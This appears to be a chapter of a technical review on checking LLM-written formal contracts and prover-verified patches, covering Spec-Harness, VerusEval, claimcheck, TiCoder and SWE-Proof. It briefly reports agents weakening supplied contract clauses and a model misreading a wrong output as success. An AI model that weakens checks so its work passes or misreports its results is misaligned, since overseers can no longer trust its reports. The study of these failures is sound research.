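Empty contracts are common enough to make the check worthwhile. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 Java contracts that a prover had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group had no annotations at all.

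The contracts also included some from Houdini, an older tool that starts with many candidate clauses and deletes those the prover refutes. The prover assumes preconditions and never refutes them, so Houdini keeps even those that contradict each other. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of any method in the study, but in 91% of its accepted contracts with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

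### Known inputs and outputs

A known input and its correct output can show that a contract is too strong. We substitute both values into the contract and use the prover to check whether they satisfy it. This check needs no code, so we can do it before anyone writes a patch. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed doing it symbolically, because many contracts contain quantifiers and cannot simply be run like a program. An issue report often supplies a suitable pair. For example, a user who reports that max returns 0 for an array holding 0 and 1 presumably expects 1.

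The contract for min_sublist passes, since [3] is as short as the shortest list in S. An empty postcondition would also pass, because testing a contract on correct outputs cannot show that it is too weak.

The precondition needs to be tested separately from the postcondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a contract whose postcondition scored perfectly, accepting every correct output and rejecting every wrong one in their tests, but whose precondition excluded every input the routine had to handle.

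Even proofs about single pairs can be difficult. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested contracts for 164 short programming problems in the proof assistant Rocq, with a language model writing the proofs. The best model's contracts passed all the tests for 46 problems (28%). But of the 164 contracts that experts wrote and reviewed, the same model could prove all the correct pairs for only 50. The 28% therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the contracts.

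Running the contract as an assertion avoids these proofs. In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) had models write contracts for 1,159 functions in two large C++ projects, then used fuzzing to look for runs that violated them. The most successful model wrote contracts for which fuzzing found no violations for 86% of the functions in one project and 78% in the other. Of those contracts, 6% in the first project and 17% in the second imposed no requirements.

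Fuzzing can refute a contract but cannot confirm one. The outputs in this experiment also came from the existing code, so a contract that correctly described a bug would pass the fuzzing. The method is therefore useful for recording old behaviour that a patch should preserve, but not for finding out what should change to resolve the issue.

### Mutated outputs and mutated code

To find contracts that are too weak, we can change a correct output and check that the contract rejects the result. For min_sublist, changing [3] to [3, 0] doesn't reveal the weakness, because the contract correctly rejects the longer list. Changing [3] to [9] does, because the contract accepts the wrong answer. The check's usefulness therefore depends on which wrong outputs we choose, and Lahiri suggests that they should resemble mistakes that people and models actually make.

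A changed output may also be correct. If two lists in S tie for shortest, either is a correct answer, so a good contract will not reject every change.

A contract can be too weak and too strong at once. Misu and colleagues give the example of changeCase, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. In simplified notation, a language model's contract for it was:

```
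changeCase (c)
  require   'A' <= c <= 'z'
  ensure    if 'a' <= c <= 'z' then 'A' <= result <= 'Z'
```

For the input b, the routine should return B, but the postcondition also allows Q. For the input B, it allows any character. The precondition excludes + and ~, which the routine handles correctly. The contract needs a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition, but the prover accepted it as it was.

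An older approach mutates the code instead of the output. It inserts small faults into the program and measures the fraction that make the proof fail. With 33 faulty versions of changeCase, this contract scored 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The scores rank the contracts correctly but don't show what to change. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two defects but raises the score only to 0.39. The score also counts a fault as detected when the proof fails because of a timeout or an unrelated difficulty in the altered code.

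Spec-Harness gives four scores instead of one. They measure how often the postcondition accepts correct outputs, how often it rejects wrong ones, how often the precondition accepts valid inputs, and how often it rejects inputs on which the routine fails. For each case, Spec-Harness tries to prove that the contract accepts the values and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds, the case doesn't count. For changeCase, separate scores can direct the model to both clauses.

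Of the contracts the prover accepted, 65% allowed at least three quarters of the correct outputs, but only 36% also rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. This standard matched the judgement of two human reviewers on 67 of 100 sampled contracts, so it is a rough guide.

The scores were more useful as feedback. Misu and colleagues let coding agents see them while writing contracts, then used separate tests for the final evaluation. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol produced verified contracts that met the standard for 75% of tasks in one benchmark, up from 60%, and 41% in another, up from 25%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, and on the second benchmark the share of its contracts that verified fell from 68% to 45%, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

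Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference program, so its scores measure how well a contract describes code that is already right. When the code needs repair, the correct outputs must come from the issue, trusted tests or a person.

### Comparison with a trusted contract

If someone has already written a good contract, the prover can compare the model's contract with it for all inputs. Let P and Q be the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. VerusEval asks Verus to prove four implications:

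- P₀ ⇒ P: the model's contract permits every input that the reference permits.
- P ⇒ P₀: it permits no others.
- Q ⇒ Q₀: it allows only results that the reference allows.
- Q₀ ⇒ Q: it allows all of them.

For min_sublist, three of these hold. The third fails because the result [9] satisfies Q but not Q₀, so the model's contract is too weak.

The study covered 13,716 generated files, each containing a program, a contract and a proof, for 762 small tasks. Verus accepted about half of the files, and the researchers examined 7,081. Only 42.3% of these passed all three semantic checks: vacuity, input-output cases and comparison with the reference. The input-output cases, which included wrong outputs and invalid inputs, rejected 23.6%. Of the files that passed every available case, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

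The remaining 36.8% are not necessarily wrong, because a failed equivalence proof does not show that two contracts differ. Nair and colleagues describe a contract for removing duplicates and sorting the result. It required strictly increasing order and the same set of numbers as the input, while the reference contract required a sorted rearrangement of the input without its duplicates. The two contracts are equivalent, but an automatic search found no proof.

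In VerusEval, the only evidence against more than half of the files that failed a check was a failed comparison proof. About 1,700 files, or 24% of those accepted, had firmer evidence against them, either a failed input-output case or a proof that the contract was vacuous. The true share of defective contracts could be higher, because the input-output cases also miss some defects.

Wang and colleagues measured this by altering 943 contracts. The cases exposed 82% of the changes. In one task, they missed the deletion of the condition N > 0 because every invalid input also broke another condition, which required the array to have length N. Each invalid input should therefore break only one condition where possible. The cases also missed all 72 changes that made a postcondition stronger, since the correct program still satisfied the new version.

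The references had defects too. The researchers picked out 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. The reference for min_array, which returns the smallest element of an array, omitted the requirement that the result be an element. All 11 accepted contracts from five models included it. After the researchers added it, Verus proved 10 of the 11 contracts equivalent to the reference. The models' agreement helped here, but they all had a correct program to work from, which is not the case when a patch is needed.

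Nair and colleagues found that a reference for the area of a triangle constrained the result only when the base was zero. With a base of 2 and a height of 3, it allowed an area of 999. They seem to have overlooked a mistake in another example, a reference for adding two integers. They describe it as algebraically the same as the model's contract and treat a failed equivalence proof as inconclusive. As printed, however, the reference requires only that there be some number that is the correct sum if the routine returns it. Any number the routine does not return meets this condition, so every program satisfies the reference. ExVerus's faulty loop invariant for finding a maximum had the same flaw.

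The models tested in VerusEval, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are not the newest, so its percentages may understate how well current models do. The results also give a reason not to judge newer models only by how often Verus accepts their files. Verus accepted one DeepSeek model's files 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but the two models showed no clear difference in how often their contracts matched the references.

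An issue rarely comes with a trusted contract, but the same comparison can be useful between two contracts that different models wrote from the same issue. If the solver finds a result that one contract allows and the other forbids, a person can decide which is right.

### Translating the contract back

Another check needs only the original request. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one model translate the contract into plain English and a second model compare the translation with the request. The first model doesn't see the request, because a model that expects a contract about sorting may read sorting into it.

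One of their examples is a Dafny routine that should remove the first element of an array. The contract requires the result to equal a[0..a.Length - 1], a slice that is easy to misread and that leaves out the last element instead. The first model's translation described the result as all elements except the last, and the second model flagged the contradiction.

The Dafny part of the benchmark has 180 pairs in which the request and contract agree and 182 in which they don't. The supplied code still verifies against all 182 mismatched contracts. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected. The claimcheck tool scored 93%, while a single model that saw both texts scored 84%, or 89% with the same hints about what to look for. In a variant where the second model also saw the contract, the advantage shrank as that model got stronger,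 and almost disappeared for the strongest.

This check catches contracts that differ from the request, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the request itself. If the request is "remove duplicates", a faithful translation of the contract might be "keeps one copy of each number", which the second model could reasonably accept. The user might have meant something else, and could tell from the translation without being able to read Dafny.

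### Questions to the user

Lahiri argues that only the user can finally judge whether a contract is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. In the 2024 paper, Lahiri adds that no algorithm can ensure that a contract matches that intent. The practical problem is to learn as much as possible about the intent by asking the user a few easy questions.

TiCoder shows the user tests on which a model's candidate programs disagree, and the user can answer yes, no or undefined to each. In Lahiri's example, the task is to find the shared elements of two lists. One test gives [2, 2] as the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The user answers no, which means the result should not contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them.

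*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes the study of 15 developers mentioned earlier. Participants also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and the tests they approved remained available to check later versions. The improvement from 40% to 84% is large, but developers using the tool still misjudged about one program in six, and the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

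TiCoder can also miss a mistake that all the candidate programs share. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, they all return [1, 2, 3, 4] for the earlier list, and there is no disagreement to ask the user about. Candidates from different models may help, though they can share assumptions too. Generating enough candidates also takes a lot of compute for larger changes.

The earlier check for contracts that allow two different results can also suggest questions, without relying on the candidate programs. For min_sublist, a tool could ask the user whether both [3] and [9] are acceptable for S. To answer, the user only has to know what the routine is for. The check would not catch the misreading of "remove duplicates" if the model's contract allowed exactly one result, so at least one question should be about an ordinary example from the issue.

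### People and models together

Meyer proposes that people and models develop the contract and the code together, an approach he calls "vibe-contracting". They specify a little, implement a little and run the prover. When a proof fails, they correct the contract, the code or both. Meyer argues that verification already works this way in practice, because hardly anyone gets either part right on the first try. Small steps also give the person less to review at a time, and the model can write tedious annotations such as loop invariants.

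In this plan, the prover checks only whether the contract and code agree, so a misreading shared by both can survive every round. Meyer acknowledges that hallucinations are now a risk for contracts as well as code, but offers no experiment on how well people catch them. As with Proof2Fix, a failed proof can also lead to a change in the contract when the code is at fault. In the study of contracts for C programs, rounds of revision increased GPT-5.5's successes on correct programs from 110 to 166. On wrong programs, success required a contract faithful to the description and a failed proof, and the number of successes fell from 256 to 251.

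A person's review of the contract is most valuable before the model writes the patch and whenever the model proposes changing the contract. Examples and a plain-English translation of the contract can help with both reviews. For "remove duplicates", the first review could start by asking what [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become.

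## Verified patches for real repository issues

A contract for "remove duplicates" takes a few lines, but an issue in a real project usually concerns code that depends on thousands of other functions, and it rarely specifies the correct result in full. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such issues from 12 Python projects and, like SWE-bench, scores patches with hidden tests.

SWE-Proof, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, adds a contract and a completed proof to each of the 500 issues. The median fix adds four lines, removes two and changes one file. Ma and colleagues specified every issue separately for three provers: Nagini, which checks Python code annotated with contracts; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean. Nagini and Velvet rely on an SMT solver, while in Lean an agent writes the proof and the kernel checks it.

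### A histogram that runs off the plot

One issue comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library. For one style of histogram, the vertical axis was too short and cut off part of the drawing. The library had calculated the limits from a simplified list of the outline's points, and the simplification had dropped some that mattered. The contract asks for the smallest box around all the points. In simplified notation:

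```
bounds (points)
  ensure   if there are no points, there is no box
           otherwise every point lies inside the box,
           and each side of the box touches a point
```

Along each axis, this combines the contract of max with the corresponding contract for min. Without the last clause, any sufficiently large box would satisfy the specification.

The fixed code lists the points by calling an existing function that the patch doesn't change. Ma and colleagues wrote an axiom for this function instead of verifying it. The axiom states that, in the mode that keeps everything, the function returns exactly the original points in order. Given this axiom, a short loop that widens the box one point at a time satisfies the contract, and Lean accepts the proof. The same proof cannot succeed for the old code, which uses the simplified points that the axiom doesn't cover.

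The verified loop is written in Lean, but Matplotlib is written in Python, so the task also includes a Python patch that is supposed to make the same change. The tests run on this Python patch, which the proof does not cover.

### How the contracts were checked

Language models wrote the contracts, axioms and proofs. The model that wrote a contract had access to the issue, the old code, the reference patch and the hidden tests. It adjusted the contract by checking whether a program could satisfy it and still fail one of those tests.

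Each axiom had to pass two checks. First, a fuzzer ran the real function on random and hand-picked inputs to look for results that violated the axiom. Then the prover tried to complete the proof using the axiom. An axiom that failed either check was sent back for revision. An axiom may be weaker than what the function guarantees, as long as the proof goes through. It may not describe code that the patch changes, because it could then assume the fix. With Nagini, 137 of the 500 tasks needed axioms, 264 in all. Lean needed only three, because it can often define the other function outright or prove the result for every way that function might behave.

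A task had to pass thirteen checks before release. The corrected program had to verify, and the old one had to fail under the same contract. The checks also included small changes to the corrected program, such as swapping an operator, and the provers rejected 99.2% of the altered versions. Other language models, acting as auditors, tried to write wrong programs that the prover would accept. Their claim that a contract was weak counted only if they produced such a program.

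These attacks found real gaps. One Django issue reports that deleting a simple object leaves its old identifier in memory. The fix is one line. An early contract for it accepted a program that took the number of deleted rows from the database's own records instead of from the deletion's return value. That lookup takes a second database query, and one of Django's tests requires exactly one query. Ma and colleagues rewrote the contract to forbid the program from reading those records. Auditors then tried 20 programs against the new version. It accepted one, a correct patch written in a different order, which passed all the hidden tests.

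### Three links without a proof

All this work supports a claim that Ma and colleagues call "Verify ⇒ Resolve". If

- a program satisfies the contract, given the axioms, and
- a Python patch is equivalent to that program inside the repository,

then the patch resolves the issue, meaning that it passes the hidden tests. The prover establishes only the first condition. Ma and colleagues state plainly that the claim "is not a proof", and they name three places where it depends on other evidence.

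The first is the step from intent to contract. An issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a list of probability thresholds can begin with a value above 1, and suggests capping the values at 1. The maintainers instead made the first value infinite, and both the hidden tests and the SWE-Proof contract check for infinity. A patch that did what the issue suggested would fail both the tests and the proof. So in this benchmark, "intended behaviour" means what the maintainers eventually did, even where the issue asked for something else.

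The second is the step from an axiom to the real function. Across SWE-Proof and its extension to a second benchmark, the axiom tests made 25.7 million observations of real functions and found no violation in any released task. This is strong evidence, especially since many tests used extreme values, but it doesn't prove that the axioms hold for every input.

The third is the step from the verified program to the Python patch. A Nagini program is already Python, so Ma and colleagues could remove its annotations and run it beside the patched function. For Velvet and Lean, they had to run a Python translation written by a language model, which they call "the weakest link in the guarantee". Lean has the fewest axioms and the smallest program to trust, but its connection to the code people will use is weaker than Nagini's.

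When an agent submits its own program and patch, three language-model judges read both and vote on whether they behave alike. The judges accepted all but 24 of 4,987 submissions. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a closely related skill and show how such a judge can go wrong. Two patches to Django were meant to print the last two digits of a year:

```
format(year, "04d")[-2:]
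'%02d' % (year % 100)
```

The Django file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes on the year 476. With Python's built-in `format`, both patches would return 76. A judge called the patches equivalent because it assumed the built-in function, and a formal program built on the same assumption would have passed verification.

Ugare and Chandra asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether pairs of patches would get the same test results, without letting it run the project's code. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs it was right 78% of the time. A template that made it trace each test and cite evidence raised this to 89%, and it reached 93% on 200 more typical patches, each compared with the reference patch. In about half of the remaining mistakes on the difficult pairs, the model missed a difference. In others, it guessed what a library function did from its name,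 or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it.

An error rate of that size would not by itself undermine the 4,987 verdicts, since most submissions may well have been faithful translations. A bigger limitation is that the judges saw only submissions whose patches had already passed the hidden tests. A verified program with an equivalent patch that fails those tests would contradict "Verify ⇒ Resolve", but the scoring cannot record such a case.

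### Patches that passed every test

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 425 of the 500 issues (85.0%) without a contract or a prover. Auditors then looked for differences in behaviour between each of those patches and the reference patch. A difference counted only if the auditor could write a test that failed with Claude's patch and passed with the reference. After this audit, 291 patches remained (58.2% of the issues).

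The audit overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 32%. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as 26.8% of the patches that passed, or about a quarter, but 26.8 is the difference in percentage points, measured against all 500 issues.

The true share of wrong patches could be higher or lower. It could be higher because auditors can miss faults, and they found these by writing tests rather than by using a solver to prove that none exist. It could be lower because the reference patch may do something that nobody needs. For example, if it happens to return customers alphabetically, a test can show that another patch returns them in a different order, but not whether the order matters. The auditors had the formal contract and discarded differences that the task did not require, but that contract also came from the reference patch. No human reviewed a sample of the 134.

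The paper's account of this audit is also inconsistent. One appendix lists a completed run over all 500 issues next to a statement that the audit of the unaided patches "has not been run". The paper gives two fault rates, 29% and 32%, in different passages for a similar audit of 421 passing patches from another setting. The range is plausible but needs a cleaner measurement.

### What a supplied contract is worth

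Ma and colleagues next gave Claude different kinds of help. They ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are much larger. All figures below are based on the hidden tests, so they are directly comparable within each column. Ranges cover the three provers.

| What Claude had | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The issue | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| The issue and a prover, with a contract to write itself | 83.8–85.6% | 49.2–50.8% |
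| The issue and the places to edit | 88.2% | 61.2% |
| A correct formal contract | 94.0–96.2% | 55.8–59.9% |
| Requirements in structured English | 97.8% | 73.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a correct contract raised the average to 95.1%. The average was still 94.2% when Claude also had to prove that a program satisfied the contract and submit a matching patch. Weakening the contract does not explain this result, because in four runs with Nagini, at least 99.9% of the supplied clauses remained, and only one submission changed a clause and still passed.

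These contracts contained information that nobody has while an issue is still open, because their author had seen the correct patch and the hidden tests. The scikit-learn contract gave Claude the whole fix, which was to use infinity. Ma and colleagues found between 11 and 37 tasks per prover where a faithful contract had to reveal such information, and they say the results with supplied contracts should be read as an upper bound. They have revised 449 of the 500 contracts since the experiment, so most of the released versions differ from those Claude used.

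Part of the gain comes from knowing where to edit, because a contract names the functions involved. In the main results, providing a contract scored 6.9 points higher than naming the locations alone. In the appendix, where the comparison was repeated four times with Nagini, the gain was 4.1 points. Most of the difference comes from the locations-only setting, which scored 88.2% in the main results but between 91.4% and 93.0% in the four runs. For fixes that touch more than one file, a contract improved on the unaided result by 19.8 points but gave no improvement over naming the locations alone.

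The paper's conclusion that only formal contracts close the gap left by tests relies partly on a comparison with structured English. With a supplied description in English, Claude's score fell from 97.8% to 80.0% once the auditors searched its patches for faults. With a formal contract, the score fell by less than one point under a stricter check. But that check required a proof and the judges' agreement that program and patch matched, and no formal submission went through the search for faults.

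The appendix acknowledges this and says the gap does not show that structured English is a weaker way of describing behaviour, but the main text concludes that it does. On the one test applied to every patch, English did slightly better for SWE-bench Verified and much better for SWE-bench Pro, possibly because the English requirements covered more. For the Django deletion, they mention that the identifier may have a different name in some models, which none of the formal contracts states in those terms.

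Even with a correct contract, a model still has to write the patch. In their later training experiments on this benchmark, Ma and colleagues gave models the contract and asked only for a verified Nagini program. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 97.3% of the held-out tasks, and a trained open model with 35 billion parameters succeeded on all of them. In the two runs described earlier, the open model also had to patch the repository, and neither run verified more than 89.9% of the programs or resolved more than 72.5% of the issues. That experiment did not check whether the program and patch matched. The study shares its first author with SWE-Proof, so it extends the result but does not independently replicate it.

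### When the agent writes the contract

Without a supplied contract, the prover did not help. Over four runs with Nagini, asking Claude to write a contract and prove that a program met it lowered the share of resolved issues by an average of 0.25 percentage points, a difference well within chance. It also more than doubled the text the model had to process.

In one of the runs where Claude had to submit a contract, a verified program and a patch, its patches passed the hidden tests for 431 issues and failed for 69. All 69 failing patches came with a completed proof, so the proofs excluded none of them. The only two submissions without a proof had patches that passed. The pass rate was 86% both for patches with a proof and for all patches.

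In about three quarters of these runs, Claude edited the repository before it had a verified program, so the contract mostly recorded a decision Claude had already made.

A Django issue about a date form shows that a patch can fail despite a valid proof. Entering the year 1234567821345678 crashed the server because the number is too large for Python's date function. The form already handled invalid dates, such as 30 February, by returning the three numbers as text. Claude extended this fallback to numbers that are too large. Its contract allowed either a valid date or the fallback, and required the fallback whenever the date function failed. Nagini accepted the program on the first attempt.

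The patched form no longer crashed. It returned "1234567821345678-1-1", and Claude saw this output in its own check and took it as a sign of success. The hidden tests require "0-0-0", a fixed value that the form then rejects as invalid. Claude's contract doesn't specify the returned text, so both outputs satisfy it. To rule out the wrong one, a contract has to treat an impossible date and an oversized number as separate cases and specify the text for each.

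To measure this kind of failure directly, Ma and colleagues asked Claude for a contract and a verified program without a patch. Three auditors judged each contract, using the prover and the real library functions. On average, 56% passed. A contract could fail for more than one reason:

| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Left required behaviour out | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
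| Ruled out correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Accepted a wrong version of a function it described | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Excluded valid inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Used a false axiom | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The contracts were usually accurate, but they left too much out. Nearly every program satisfied its own contract, so proving was not the difficulty. The results also varied from run to run. Over four attempts with Nagini, Claude wrote an acceptable contract every time for 118 issues, never for 139, and sometimes for the other 243.

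Some of these failures may not be Claude's fault. In a separate run on the date form, the auditors, who had seen the reference patch and the names of the hidden tests, unanimously rejected a contract because it didn't require "0-0-0". The issue, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes a crash but doesn't specify what the form should return. A careful programmer might have avoided echoing the enormous year, but could hardly have guessed the exact text. The published figures do not separate behaviour that Claude overlooked from behaviour that the issue never mentioned. A better model could overlook less, but someone would still have to ask the maintainers about behaviour missing from the issue.

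The auditors are also language models. All three agreed on 82% of the contracts in the Nagini runs, but copies of one model can miss the same errors. Ma and colleagues calibrated them against a stronger model and test results, not human judgments.

### Does a good contract predict a good patch?

Ma and colleagues also audited the contracts that Claude wrote alongside its patches. The auditors did not see the patches or their test results. They rejected 92% of the contracts from unresolved issues and 51% of those from resolved issues.

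This does not show that better contracts would have produced better patches, because a vague issue makes both the contract and the patch harder to get right. Ma and colleagues reply that the auditors also rejected many contracts from resolved issues, so the audit cannot simply be measuring success. That is true, but the difficulty of the issues could still explain much of the difference. The paper is also unclear about whether the auditors saw the reference patch. It calls this the same audit as the one in which they did, but elsewhere lists only the contract, the issue and the prover as available to them. If they did see the reference patch, they would naturally have rejected contracts that missed whatever the hidden tests check.

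The audit result is still useful to someone deciding whether to accept a patch. In the four Nagini runs, about 15% of all patches failed the hidden tests. The failure rate was only 2.1% when the patch's contract passed the audit and 22.3% when it did not, so most patches with rejected contracts still passed the tests. An accepted contract is therefore a fairly good sign, and a rejected one is a reason to look more closely. But these rates measure the reliability of a proof together with an audit, and in practice the auditors would have no reference patch to consult.

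### Larger changes

SWE-bench Pro tests whether the method works beyond small fixes. Its reference patches add or modify nine functions and 146 lines on average, although the issue reports are about as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. Ma and colleagues built verified versions of 242 of the 266 Python tasks with all three provers. They succeeded on two more with only some of the provers.

The remaining 22 failed with every prover because a contract made of pre- and postconditions could not distinguish the old code from the new. Sixteen of these changes only moved or renamed code. In one, the browser qutebrowser gave six commands a new prefix. Two changed how a function is called, two changed an internal data structure without changing its contents, and two changed effects outside the values that the contract describes. The old programs satisfied the same contracts as the new ones, so the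 check requiring the old code to fail was right to reject these tasks. Renaming a command can matter a great deal to the people who type it, but a proof about computed values does not cover that change.

Even for the 242 successful tasks, the proof covers only a small part of the change. A Nagini contract describes 1.2 functions on average. Ma and colleagues explain that most of a large patch consists of call sites, routine updates and test support, and that the contract covers the central behaviour. The central behaviour may be the right part to prove, but an agent still has to get the rest right to pass the tests.

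This may be why a supplied formal contract did not help here. Claude resolved 55.8–59.9% of the tasks with one and 61.2% without. Ma and colleagues suggest that the contract led it to focus on one part of the edit. Another possible reason is that many SWE-bench Pro tests import functions under names that the issue does not give, and the contracts were designed not to reveal names from the reference patch. When Claude wrote its own contracts, its score fell by more than ten points. In the separate contract-writing task, the auditors accepted only 31–49% of its contracts.

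The audit overturned an even larger share of passing patches than it did on the smaller issues. It reduced the unaided result from 61.2% to 17.4%, so the auditors overturned roughly 106 of the 148 passing patches. Ma and colleagues attribute this to hidden tests that exercise less of the changed behaviour. A patch of this size also has many more chances to differ from the reference in harmless ways. Someone would have to read a sample of the overturned patches to estimate how many were wrong.
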